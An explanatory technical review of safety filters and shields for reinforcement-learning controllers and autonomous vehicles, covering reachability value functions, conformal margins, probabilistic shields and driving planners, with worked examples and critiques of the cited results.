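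Engineers can sometimes split a system into loosely connected parts, as Fisac and colleagues did by treating vertical flight separately. They can also compute how a whole set of states moves forward in time. Das and Ornik (2026) note in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* that this method handles many dimensions better but can be too cautious, particularly for nonlinear systems.

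A neural network can replace the grid altogether. It takes a state and returns an estimate of V, and training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the recursion at sampled states. Since the recursion also has wrong solutions, such as −100 everywhere, researchers often train the network towards a discounted version:

(1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where γ is slightly below 1. This version leaves out the disturbance. It has a single solution, which the exact iteration reaches from any starting values.

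However, the discount mixes the present distance from failure into the value. Suppose a system will stay 1 m clear of the failure region until, k steps from now, it is 1 m inside it. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.98, this is positive whenever k is at least 35, so the current state counts as safe even though the system is certain to fail. With γ closer to 1, only failures further in the future are missed.

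Approximation errors can invalidate the safety guarantee even without a discount. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the region a network marks as safe may contain failure states, or states from which the system cannot remain in the region. In either case, V ≥ 0 no longer implies that the system can stay safe forever, and a small error at the edge of the region is enough to cause this.

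### Proving a learned value function correct

Yang and colleagues restore the guarantee by proving that a network's safe region has neither defect. They first train the network roughly, then search for batches of counterexamples and retrain on them. Once the search finds almost none, they write the requirements as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem. A solver then either proves that no counterexample exists or returns one for further training.

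The proof has to cover every state, so it is slow. Checking a relatively small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. Retraining on counterexamples also tends to shrink the safe region, sometimes until nothing is left. Yang and colleagues counter this by training the network to include harmless states that can enter the region in one step. They obtained verified networks for all nine tasks in their benchmark. The guarantee holds indefinitely for every state in the region, but it assumes a deterministic model with no disturbance, so errors in the model can still invalidate it.

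Shih and colleagues train a safe policy in advance. While the robot is running, they simulate this policy from the robot's current state with different possible values for unknown quantities such as mass. The smallest distance to failure in these simulations, rather than the network's stored values, determines whether the robot may continue its task. The method is similar to model predictive shielding with a learned backup, and is likewise conservative if the model is right and the simulation runs for long enough.

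### Ensembles with conformal margins

A statistical margin is easier to obtain than a proof. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) tested one on a simulated car that had to overtake another vehicle without hitting it, an oncoming vehicle or the edge of the road. The system had ten state variables. The car's ordinary controller drove straight ahead and ignored the other vehicles.

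They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own safe policy. To calibrate a network, they simulated its safe policy from 10,000 states and recorded how much the network overestimated the value the policy achieved. They then used the conformal rank formula to compute a margin from these errors, with the failure rate set to 6%. The filter switches to the safe policy if the predicted value of the next state, minus the margin, is zero or less.

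| Controller | Margin | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 23 (46%) |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 4 (8%) |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 11 (22%) |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 1 (2%) |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 2 (4%) |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 3 (6%) |
| All five, choosing a policy at every step | – | 2 (4%) |
| All five, keeping one policy until the danger passes | – | 3 (6%) |

The network with the widest margin had the most violations. Its margin was wide because its errors were large, but Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the margin also contributed to the violations, because a wide margin makes the filter take over early, in states that were rare in its safe policy's training.

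The ensemble leaves the ordinary controller in charge as long as at least one network rates the next state as safe after subtracting its margin. Otherwise, it uses the safe policy with the highest adjusted value. Tabbara and colleagues say the ensemble matches the best network. It had two violations to the best network's one, a difference too small to mean much in 50 runs. With the ensemble, engineers do not need to know in advance which networks are poor. But choosing the highest of five values favours overestimates. If each margin fails 6% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five fails could be as high as 30%.

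The margins also change when the filter switches, so the car may meet different states from those in the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can break the guarantee, so they separately test the finished filter from N new random starting states and count the failures, k. The estimated probability of a safe run is (N − k)/(N + 1). Two failures in 50 runs would give 94%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, while 20 in 500 would give 96%, with a standard deviation of just under one point. This is close to ordinary acceptance testing. The result holds even if the value function is wrong, but only for runs that start in the same kind of traffic.

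### Margins that adapt during use

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the margin at every step. Their filter has a target error rate α and a working rate αₜ, which determines the margin at step t. An error occurs when the predicted value turns out to be too high by more than the margin. After each step, the program sets

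αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the working rate by 0.04, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. A lower rate means a wider margin. The working rate can stay level only if one prediction in five is an error, so the long-run error rate approaches 20% without any assumption that past and future steps are exchangeable. If the working rate falls far enough, the margin becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over.

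Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated vehicles with value functions computed from camera images. The table gives the average number of steps per run on which the learned value was below the required level, with α = 0.2.

| Task | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering past two obstacles, about 600 steps | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| The same, with random changes to speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
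| Obstacle course, 1,000 steps | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

On the obstacle course, the adaptive margin was much safer than the fixed threshold, but the vehicle reached only about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

The counts in the table depend on the network's estimate of safety, so they are not counts of collisions. The guarantee has the same limitation, because it bounds how often, in the long run, the learned value falls below its predicted bound. If the network gives a high value to a dangerous state, the vehicle can crash even though the filter meets its target.

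### Conformal reachability for unknown dynamics

Conformal margins can also be used without a safety value function. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the next state and applies it repeatedly to predict K steps ahead. It sets the margins by measuring how far these predictions drift from the true states on 1,000 calibration trajectories. Adding the margins turns each predicted trajectory into a series of regions, and a starting state passes if none of these regions touches an unsafe state. The policy is trained both to earn reward and to pass this check, over a horizon that grows during training.

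To certify a policy, Ma and colleagues check N random starting states. If a share s of them passes, their theorem gives the probability of K safe steps as at least

(s − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where α is the allowed failure rate of the margins and δ is the allowed failure rate of the sampling. They used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these settings, the certified probability cannot exceed 83%, even if every starting state passes. Checking more states could raise the limit only to 85.5%. A higher figure would require a smaller α or δ, and a smaller α means wider margins, which fewer starting states would pass.

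The theorem assumes that the margins are 90% reliable from every starting state, whereas conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average. Adding up the failure probabilities would avoid that assumption and give a similar figure. A more basic limit is that the certificate ends after K steps, when the system may already be in a state from which failure is unavoidable.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with five other learning methods in seven simulated settings. For a cart balancing a pole, they certified a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In some of the drone tasks, two of the other methods also certified safety over long horizons, but their drones had learned to stay almost still and earned very little reward.

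## Shields: removing unsafe actions from a discrete model

A safety value function is hard to compute partly because a physical system has infinitely many states. If a system has a finite number of states, a computer can work out before deployment which actions are safe in each one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields this way for programs that learn by trial and error.

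### A game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a safety game between the controller and its environment. The controller picks actions, and the environment picks among the outcomes that a model allows. The controller loses if the system enters a fatal state. The game has no probabilities, so the controller must be able to avoid fatal states even if the worst allowed outcome happens every time.

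A program can solve the game in four steps:

1. Mark every fatal state.
2. Remove every action that may lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a robot can move back or forward near an icy ramp that ends in a drop. It sometimes slides further than intended.

| State | Back leads to | Forward leads to | Actions left at the end |
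|---|---|---|---|
| A: level floor | A | B | Both |
| B: top of the ramp | A | C or D | Back |
| C: dry patch on the ramp | B | D | Back |
| D: ice | C or E | E | None |
| E: edge | D or F | F | None |
| F: drop | – | – | Fatal |

The program starts by marking F. Both actions at E may lead to F, so the program removes them and marks E. Both actions at D may now lead to a marked state, so it marks D too. In the third round it removes "forward" at B and C. Both states still have "back", so it marks no new states, and a fourth round changes nothing.

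With luck, the robot might get from the edge back to the ice and then to the dry patch, but the environment can force a failure from either the edge or the ice. From A, B and C, the remaining actions lead only to A, B and C, so the robot can keep choosing among them indefinitely without falling. The calculation is the recursion for the safety value function, except that it labels each state safe or unsafe instead of giving it a distance. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph, according to Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

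Like the least restrictive filter, the shield removes only the actions it has to, but it can still prevent the robot from doing its job. If the robot starts on the floor and has to fetch something from the dry patch, it will never get there, because the only way is to move forward from B, which the shield removes.

### Rules that depend on the past

Some safety rules depend on more than the current situation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and users draw at most 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds before it switches again.

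They expressed this as a rule about states by adding the time since the last switch to each state. The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 93 litres, three seconds of full inflow raise the level to at most 99 litres, but at 94 the tank could reach its limit before the valve may close. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the level can fall by 3 litres before the valve may open again.

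Memory of this kind can greatly increase the number of cases a shield must consider. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, studied limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for models whose states record only position. Calculating speed takes two successive positions, acceleration three and jerk four. The researchers prove that a shield for jerk must remember the last three positions, including the current one; the next position supplies the fourth. On a road with 100 possible positions, that means 100³, or a million, histories instead of 100 states. When a system has limits of several kinds, their program handles the speed limit first and discards every history that breaks it before considering acceleration.

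Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on a simulated car that was learning to drive round a block. With the shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. However, the guarantee depends on the model. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. A shield also does not protect against a dangerous state that is marked harmless in the model.

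### Tiles with sampled transitions

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to continuous motion by dividing the state space into tiles. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bounce. The Delft group also used tiles to build its scored graph, but its controller looked only a few steps ahead, whereas Brorholt's program solves the whole graph as a safety game.

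Their main test is a bouncing ball, whose state is its height and speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller can hit the ball downwards or leave it alone, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 m up. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. The controller fails if the ball comes to rest.

In this system, failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. In the worst case, the ball keeps 85% of its speed after a bounce and rises to 0.85², or about 72%, of its previous height. A ball that peaks below about 5.5 m may therefore never reach 4 m again unless the controller hits it before the next bounce. It would then keep bouncing for about ten seconds or more, which is over 100 steps. A controller that predicted only five steps ahead would not detect the problem in time, but the fixed-point calculation does, because it has no time horizon.

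To draw the arrows between tiles exactly, a program must find every state the ball could reach from anywhere in a tile. For some hybrid systems, no algorithm can always do this. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the system from a few evenly spaced points in each tile and draw an arrow to every tile in which a simulation ends. With four points per quantity, the program runs 16 simulations of the ball for each tile and action. For random effects, such as the loss of speed in a bounce, the program can use the worst value.

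They prove that a shield computed from the exact arrows would be safe for the real system as modelled. A shield computed from sampled arrows lacks this guarantee because sampling can miss an arrow. In the ramp example, suppose no simulated run from the top of the ramp slid onto the ice. The program would leave out the arrow from B to D, and the shield would allow "forward" at B. The robot could then end up on the ice, where no action is safe.

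To look for such errors, they let a program choose random actions under each shield for a million runs, because a trained program might avoid danger by itself and hardly test the shield. For comparison, they computed the arrows with JuliaReach, a tool that finds a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

| Tile width | How the program found the arrows | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
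| 0.02 | 2 points per quantity | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per quantity | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 points per quantity | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points per quantity | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per quantity | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | No safe strategy found from the start |
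| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

If a million runs produce no failure, the probability of failure per run is below about five in a million, with 99% confidence. But this figure applies only to runs with random actions. A learning program that finds a high reward close to a missing arrow might return there in every run, so its failure rate could be much higher.

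Another of their benchmarks, a converter that must keep its output within 0.5 V of 15 V, shows that a shield built from a model with missing arrows can still pass this kind of test. On the coarsest grid, using two points per quantity produced a shield with no unsafe runs. With three or four points, the program found more arrows, and no strategy in the model was safe from the starting state, so the first shield existed only because arrows were missing. Coarse tiles may also have created paths that the real converter cannot follow, since on finer grids every version had a safe strategy and passed the test.

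### Shielding before or after learning

Engineers can use a shield to restrict a program's choices while it is learning, or add the shield only afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two on a car that had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The program that learned with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the one shielded only afterwards. The second program had learned to rely on actions that the shield blocked.

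A shield that rejects an action often has several safe replacements to choose from. In the same task, choosing the replacement with the lowest expected cost instead of a random one reduced the cost by 5.3% but led to 29% more interventions. Choosing replacements to minimise interventions reduced them by 15% but raised the cost by 3.7%. None of these choices compensated for learning without the shield.

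They also trained programs without a shield, using a penalty for each failure. Larger penalties made failures rarer but did not eliminate them. For the ball, the penalty was 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball die, and the resulting strategy was still unsafe.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may leave a robot oscillating at the edge of its safe region or stuck there. Their shield simulates several steps ahead, including its own corrections, and chooses the safe action with the best predicted outcome. Scoring affects only performance, because every action the shield can choose has already passed the safety check.

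### A shield for hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the fixed-point method to a simulated aircraft cruising at 2,500 m/s at an altitude of 35 km. The program divides the range of possible states, described by altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, into about 10,000 tiles. The controller has 20 actions, one for each combination of five angles of attack and four throttle settings.

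To prevent physical failure, the shield enforces hard limits on Mach number (between 4 and 15), airframe load, heating and dynamic pressure (the pressure caused by the aircraft's motion through the air). It first removes actions that would break a limit in one step, then actions that lead to tiles with no acceptable action. A separate "safety box" extends 8 km, 800 m/s and 5° either side of the cruising values. The aircraft may leave this box and can recover from doing so, but it loses reward.

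In Rastgoftar's simulated flight, the aircraft started at too steep an angle, returned to the box and stayed there without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar presents this as guaranteed by the shield, but the program tests each action from only one representative state per tile. Ten thousand tiles allow about ten intervals for each of the four quantities. If the speed intervals covered the whole permitted range, each would be more than Mach 1 wide, so an action that is safe from the representative state could break the limit from another state in the same tile.

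Large tiles can also hide slow changes. If the representative state does not leave its tile within one short time step, the graph shows the aircraft staying there for ever, although the real aircraft would eventually drift out. Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty in the dynamics to future work.

### Allowing a small risk at each step

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, however unlikely, which can leave a system with almost nothing to do. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model that gives each outcome a probability. It first computes the smallest achievable probability of failure within h steps:

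r_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′.

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. The value of r is 1 in every fatal state, and r₀ is 0 in all others. The shield allows an action if its sum is at most a threshold ε. Like the tile score, this sum is an average over outcomes, but it weights them by probability instead of equally.

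Koenighofer and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%. With ε = 0, the drone had to fly round a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, staying a little further from the walls than it did without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with ε = 0 or without a shield.

However, the threshold does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a run has four steps, action A is safe, and action B causes a crash with a probability of 10%. At every step, a shield with ε = 10% allows B, because the program could choose A from then on. A program that chooses B all four times crashes with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Smaller risks add up too. A 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps gives

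1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the total at 1%, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe this problem and accept it. They object that counting earlier risks tends to make a shield conservative and hard to compute, and that it restricts a program because of dangers it has already escaped. But an operator who sets a limit of 10% per run expects a crash in about one run in ten, and in the four-step example there could be a crash in one run in three.

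### Limiting the risk of a whole run

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) developed shields that enforce a limit on the whole run. Markov decision processes (MDPs) are models that give the probability of each outcome of an action. They first prove that such a shield must interfere with some acceptable programs.

A version of the proof uses a robot that arrives at one of two doors with equal probability. At either door, it can wait safely or go through and crash. The robot may crash in at most 50% of runs. A program that sends the robot through only the left door, or only the right, crashes in half of its runs and is acceptable. A program that sends it through whichever door it reaches crashes every time. When the robot is at the left door, the shield has no information about what the program would have done at the right one. If the shield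 allows the crash at both doors, it permits a program that breaks the limit, but if it blocks the crash at either door, it interferes with an acceptable program.

An optimistic shield assumes that the program would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

Σ (probability of the path so far) × (lowest risk achievable after the choice − lowest risk achievable before it).

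Going through either door adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the optimistic shield allows both crashes. A pessimistic shield assumes the greatest possible risk on the other paths and blocks both. It always stays within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a strict shield.

To allow more choices without exceeding the limit, Heck and colleagues build a shield from a log of earlier choices. They start with a strict shield and consider the logged choices one by one. They add a choice if the highest probability of failure that any program could then reach is within the limit. At the doors, adding the left crash gives a worst case of 50%, so the shield allows it. Adding the right crash as well would give 100%, so the shield still blocks it. The order of the log matters because the shield would have allowed the right crash if it had come first.

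The shield can also start without a log and learn from each run, but it must add new choices only after the run ends. If it added them during a run, it would allow the left crash whenever the robot arrived at the left door and the right crash whenever it arrived at the right one.

The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of actions the shield allowed. "Greedy" programs ignore safety, and "random" ones choose among all actions with equal probability. The per-step shield limits how much risk a single action may add.

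| Task and program | Limit | Failures with no shield | Strict shield | Per-step shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 5.0%; 85% |
| Slippery corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Drone, small map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Drone, large map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20.0%; 74% |
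| Drone, small map, random | 20% | 96.2% | 0%; 72% | 5.2%; 84% | 0%; 72% |

In these examples, the per-step shield often behaved like a strict shield or no shield. On the large map, it allowed more actions than the new shield and had fewer failures, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

In the last row, the shield built from a log was no better than the strict one. It adds a choice only for the exact history in which that choice occurred, and a program that acts at random seldom repeats a history. A version that used only the current state allowed 81% of actions there, with failures in 2.7% of runs. But it allowed only 24% for the greedy program on the same map, because it did not account for earlier risks.

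These shields are slower and use more memory than strict ones. On the small drone map, the version that learns between runs handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the strict shield, and used about 430 MB of additional memory instead of 2 MB. All of them also require the model's probabilities to be known exactly.

### Risk budgets and estimated probabilities

The impossibility proof applies to shields whose only inputs are the path taken and the choice proposed. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the program must also carry a risk budget and decide before each step how much risk to assign to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these amounts must not exceed the current budget. Each state must also receive at least the lowest risk achievable from it, which is 100% for a fatal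 state.

The robot starts with a budget of 50%. Before the robot knows which door it will reach, the program might assign 100% to the left door and 0% to the right, which allows a crash at the left door but not at the right. Because the program must commit to these values in advance, the shield can accept either program that crashes at only one door and still rule out the one that crashes at both.

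The budget also limits the total risk across successive actions. Suppose the program with actions A and B has a budget of 19%. If it chooses B, it must assign a budget of 100% to the crash outcome, which has a 10% chance, so the budget y that remains after a safe outcome satisfies 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × y = 0.19, which gives y = 10%. A second B reduces the budget to zero, after which the program may choose only A. Its total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, equal to the original budget.

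Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also estimate the probabilities from data. If an action causes no failures in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends up to 3.6%. Their shield uses the worst-case probabilities within such intervals. A model with many transitions needs wider intervals, because the guarantee holds only if every interval contains the true probability.

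The simulations covered media streaming, a grid of bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on simple estimates often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields based on intervals stayed within the limit, although each test used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds. With few samples, the interval-based shields led to less reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

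## Cars and mobile robots: weighted forecasts and margins calibrated from data

A probabilistic shield needs a probability for every outcome. On a road, most of the uncertainty is about what other road users will do, so a car's planner forecasts their movements and scores each path the car could take against the forecast.

### MP3: ranking paths by learned costs

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) describes a planner of this kind for a self-driving car without a detailed map. A neural network turns one second of laser scans into a grid seen from above, with cells 40 cm wide. For each cell, it estimates the probability that a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist is there now and how any occupant is likely to move. The program then moves these probabilities from cell to cell to forecast which cells will be occupied over the next five seconds. It also estimates where the road and its lanes are.

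The candidate paths come from about 150 hours of human driving. The planner looks up manoeuvres that began at a similar speed, acceleration and curvature, and applies their acceleration and steering to the car's present state. Each candidate τ then receives a cost,

cost(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …,

where each f measures one kind of fault and each w is its weight. The car follows the candidate with the lowest cost.

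| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Occupied space | At each moment, the highest probability of occupation among the cells the car would cover |
| Headway | How far the car would fall short of a safe gap if something within 20 m ahead braked hard and the car braked gently, weighted by the probability that something is there |
| Leaving the road | The highest probability that a cell under the car is not road |
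| Map uncertainty | The car's speed multiplied by the uncertainty in the position and direction of the lanes |
| Lane and route | Distance and angle from the lane, minus a reward for progress along the route |
| Comfort | Jerk, sideways acceleration and sharp or sudden steering |

Unlike the fixed region weights of the Delft tile score, these terms depend on how the car would move through a place as well as on the place itself. For example, doubling the speed doubles the penalty for an unclear lane, so the planner favours slowing down where the lane is unclear.

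The occupied-space term takes the highest probability under the car instead of an average, so empty cells cannot dilute a hazard, but an uncertain forecast can. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 50 cells. If the forecast puts a pedestrian in one of them with certainty, the term is 1. If the pedestrian is equally likely to be in any of 25 of them, the term is only 0.04, even though a collision is still certain. The headway term is less affected because it sums over the cells ahead.

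### Learning the weights from human drivers

Nobody chose MP3's weights by hand. Casas and colleagues first trained the networks that produce the map and the forecasts. They then froze these networks and adjusted the weights until the path a human driver had taken cost less than the alternatives. The required gap is larger for alternatives that differ more from the human's path or that hit something. In simplified form, the training program minimises

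max over τ of max{0, cost(human) − cost(τ) + gap(τ)}.

Suppose the human's path has a cost of 3, and an alternative that hits a cyclist has a cost of 5, but the required gap between them is 4. The expression gives 3 − 5 + 4 = 2, so the program changes the weights to widen the gap. In the full version, it checks the gap for collisions separately at each moment, so that caution a second later cannot offset a collision.

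When the car is driving, however, the planner adds up the terms, so a good score on one can offset a bad score on another. For example, in an experiment with the route term, the simulated car travelled 1,614 m per collision without any route information but left its route in 44.5% of scenarios. With full route information, it left the route in 14.6% of scenarios but travelled only 1,037 m per collision. Casas and colleagues explain that a car with no route to follow can swerve anywhere to avoid a collision without penalty.

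MP3 still did much better than the five planners it was compared with. It completed 74% of 164 difficult simulated scenarios without a collision, road violation or route violation, compared with 23% for the best of the others.

### What planners do now

*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several approaches that research planners have since taken. Some use a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or a steering command. Others plan for the most likely behaviour of each road user, which is fast but can fail when someone does something rare and dangerous. A third group keeps a probability for each possible intention and plans with all of them, which takes a lot of computation.

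Contingency planners instead build a tree of paths that share a first segment and then split, with each branch handling a different forecast. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m before a crossing, and a pedestrian at the kerb will probably wait. With its weakest braking, the car needs 12.5 m to stop. It can hold its speed for 0.75 seconds and still stop in time, so a shared segment of half a second leaves both branches open. This holds whether the chance of the pedestrian crossing is 10% or 1%, whereas in a weighted sum a small enough probability makes the danger negligible.

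Huang and colleagues' planner, CogDrive, uses such a tree. Its shared segment lasts longer than the time between plans, so the car should have a new plan before it has to commit to a branch. CogDrive sorts each encounter into three kinds, roughly yielding, neutral and aggressive, so five other vehicles would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. To limit the number of branches, it considers only the nearest vehicles.

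Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a test car that still samples and scores manoeuvres, but only in emergencies. When the program predicts that the car's planned path would lead to a collision with a pedestrian, it generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres. It estimates the risk of each from a probability distribution over the pedestrian's future positions and picks the one with the lowest risk. The steering manoeuvres must stay in the lane, and a limit on how fast the car may turn gives a human driver a chance to take over if the system malfunctions.

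### Errors that the weights cannot correct

All of these planners depend on their forecasts. If MP3's network assigns zero probability to the cells where a pedestrian will be, the occupied-space term is zero whatever its weight. A contingency planner likewise has no branch for a future its forecast leaves out.

Casas and colleagues measured how much the forecast matters by training the network in two ways. They trained the first version only on where things were at the start and how they moved, so small errors in motion could build up over the five-second forecast. They trained the second version on which cells were occupied later as well. The distance travelled per collision rose from 546 m to 1,037 m with the same list of cost terms.

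MP3 also scores all its candidates against one forecast, so it cannot allow for pedestrians who react to the car's own speed.

### SPARC: a calibrated box around a pedestrian

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, addressed both problems by letting the forecast depend on the car and putting a conformal margin around it. Their controller works in a loop that repeats every 0.1 seconds:

1. A neural network predicts the pedestrian's next movement from the recent positions and speeds of both the car and the pedestrian.
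2. The program draws a box around the predicted position. The conformal rank formula sets its width in each direction from past errors.
3. A safety filter changes the car's speed as little as possible while keeping it at least 1 m from the box.

The filter uses a control barrier function, which measures how much room is left. Here it is

h = (distance from the car to the nearest point of the box) − 1 m.

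The filter allows only speeds at which h falls no faster than β(h), an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. If β(h) were 0.5h per second, the car could approach at up to 5 m/s with 10 m of room left but only 1 m/s with 2 m left.

Wang and colleagues simulated a car on a straight road with one pedestrian on a crossing. At higher car speeds, the pedestrian crossed more cautiously and moved away from the car, with large random variations. The table gives the results of 100,000 runs. "Tolerance" is the failure rate used to set the margin.

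| Controller | Runs with a collision | Relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11.20% | 100% |
| Filter without a margin | 10.80% | 96.43% |
| SPARC, tolerance 50% | 4.21% | 37.59% |
| SPARC, tolerance 25% | 1.96% | 17.50% |
| SPARC, tolerance 15% | 1.62% | 14.46% |

The filter prevented almost no collisions without the margin, because the pedestrian's random movements were large compared with the 1 m of clearance. With the widest margin, it prevented about 86% of collisions.

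The last column gives the share of collisions that remain, and Wang and colleagues note that each figure is below its tolerance, for example 14.46% against 15%. Their theorem concerns the probability that the car and the pedestrian are safe after the next step, so it does not bound this share.

The margins also suggest that the tolerance does not limit the risk of a whole run. With a tolerance of 15%, they were 0.75 along the road and 2.86 across it. The random part of the pedestrian's movement had standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 in those directions, and 85% of such errors fall within 0.72 along the road and 2.88 across it. The margins therefore appear to cover 85% of single steps in each direction, although the method defines them by the largest error in a whole run. If the errors in the two directions are independent, both stay within their margins in only 0.85² ≈ 72% of steps, so the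 pedestrian would almost certainly leave the box at some point in a run of 100 steps. Collisions were still rare because a pedestrian who leaves the box usually does not walk into the car.

The simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the car's momentum. The controller sets the car's speed directly, so the car can stop at once and its own momentum creates no lead-to-fatal states. A real car would need a barrier function that accounts for how quickly it can brake.

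The data are mismatched too, because the training and calibration records come from cars driving at constant speed, whereas the filter slows the car down near pedestrians. Because the simulated pedestrian reacts only to the present situation, records at many speeds cover much of what the filter will encounter, but not in the same proportions. A real pedestrian might also respond to the braking itself. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tried to resolve this circular dependence between plans and margins by updating the two in turn.

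### Counting only the errors that matter

SPARC's margin treats every forecasting error alike. If a pedestrian walks away from the road faster than predicted, the error widens the box as much as if the pedestrian had walked towards the car. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) proposed Directed Inclusion Safety Calibration (DISC), which counts an error only if it would make an unsafe action look safe.

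Suppose a planner must choose where a car stops behind a braking van, using a forecast of where the van will stop. In nine past cases, the van stopped up to 1.8 m further ahead than forecast and up to 1.2 m short of it. With nine errors and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the rank formula selects the largest error, so an ordinary conformal margin is 1.8 m. A van that stops further ahead than forecast only leaves more room, so DISC ignores those cases and sets the margin at 1.2 m. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the same change would shrink the 90% margin by 22%, from 1.64 to 1.28 standard deviations.

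The general method needs a family of action sets D(λ) that shrink as a caution level λ rises. In the van example, λ is the margin and D(λ) contains all the stopping points that respect it. For each past case, the program looks up what really happened and computes

V = the smallest λ for which every action in D(λ) was in fact safe.

The rank formula then picks a level from these values, and the controller may use any action in the resulting set. The set is safe in a new case exactly when that case's V is no higher than the chosen level. By the usual ranking argument, this happens with at least the required probability.

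DISC is never more cautious than an ordinary margin built from the same family. In any past case, a margin wide enough to include the true outcome removes every action the outcome made unsafe. V therefore cannot exceed the ordinary error, so the final set contains every action the ordinary method allows.

The guarantee covers the whole set of actions at once. With DISC at 90%, in at least 90% of cases every action in the set is safe, so the guarantee holds whichever one the planner picks, even if it tends to pick actions with overly favourable predictions.

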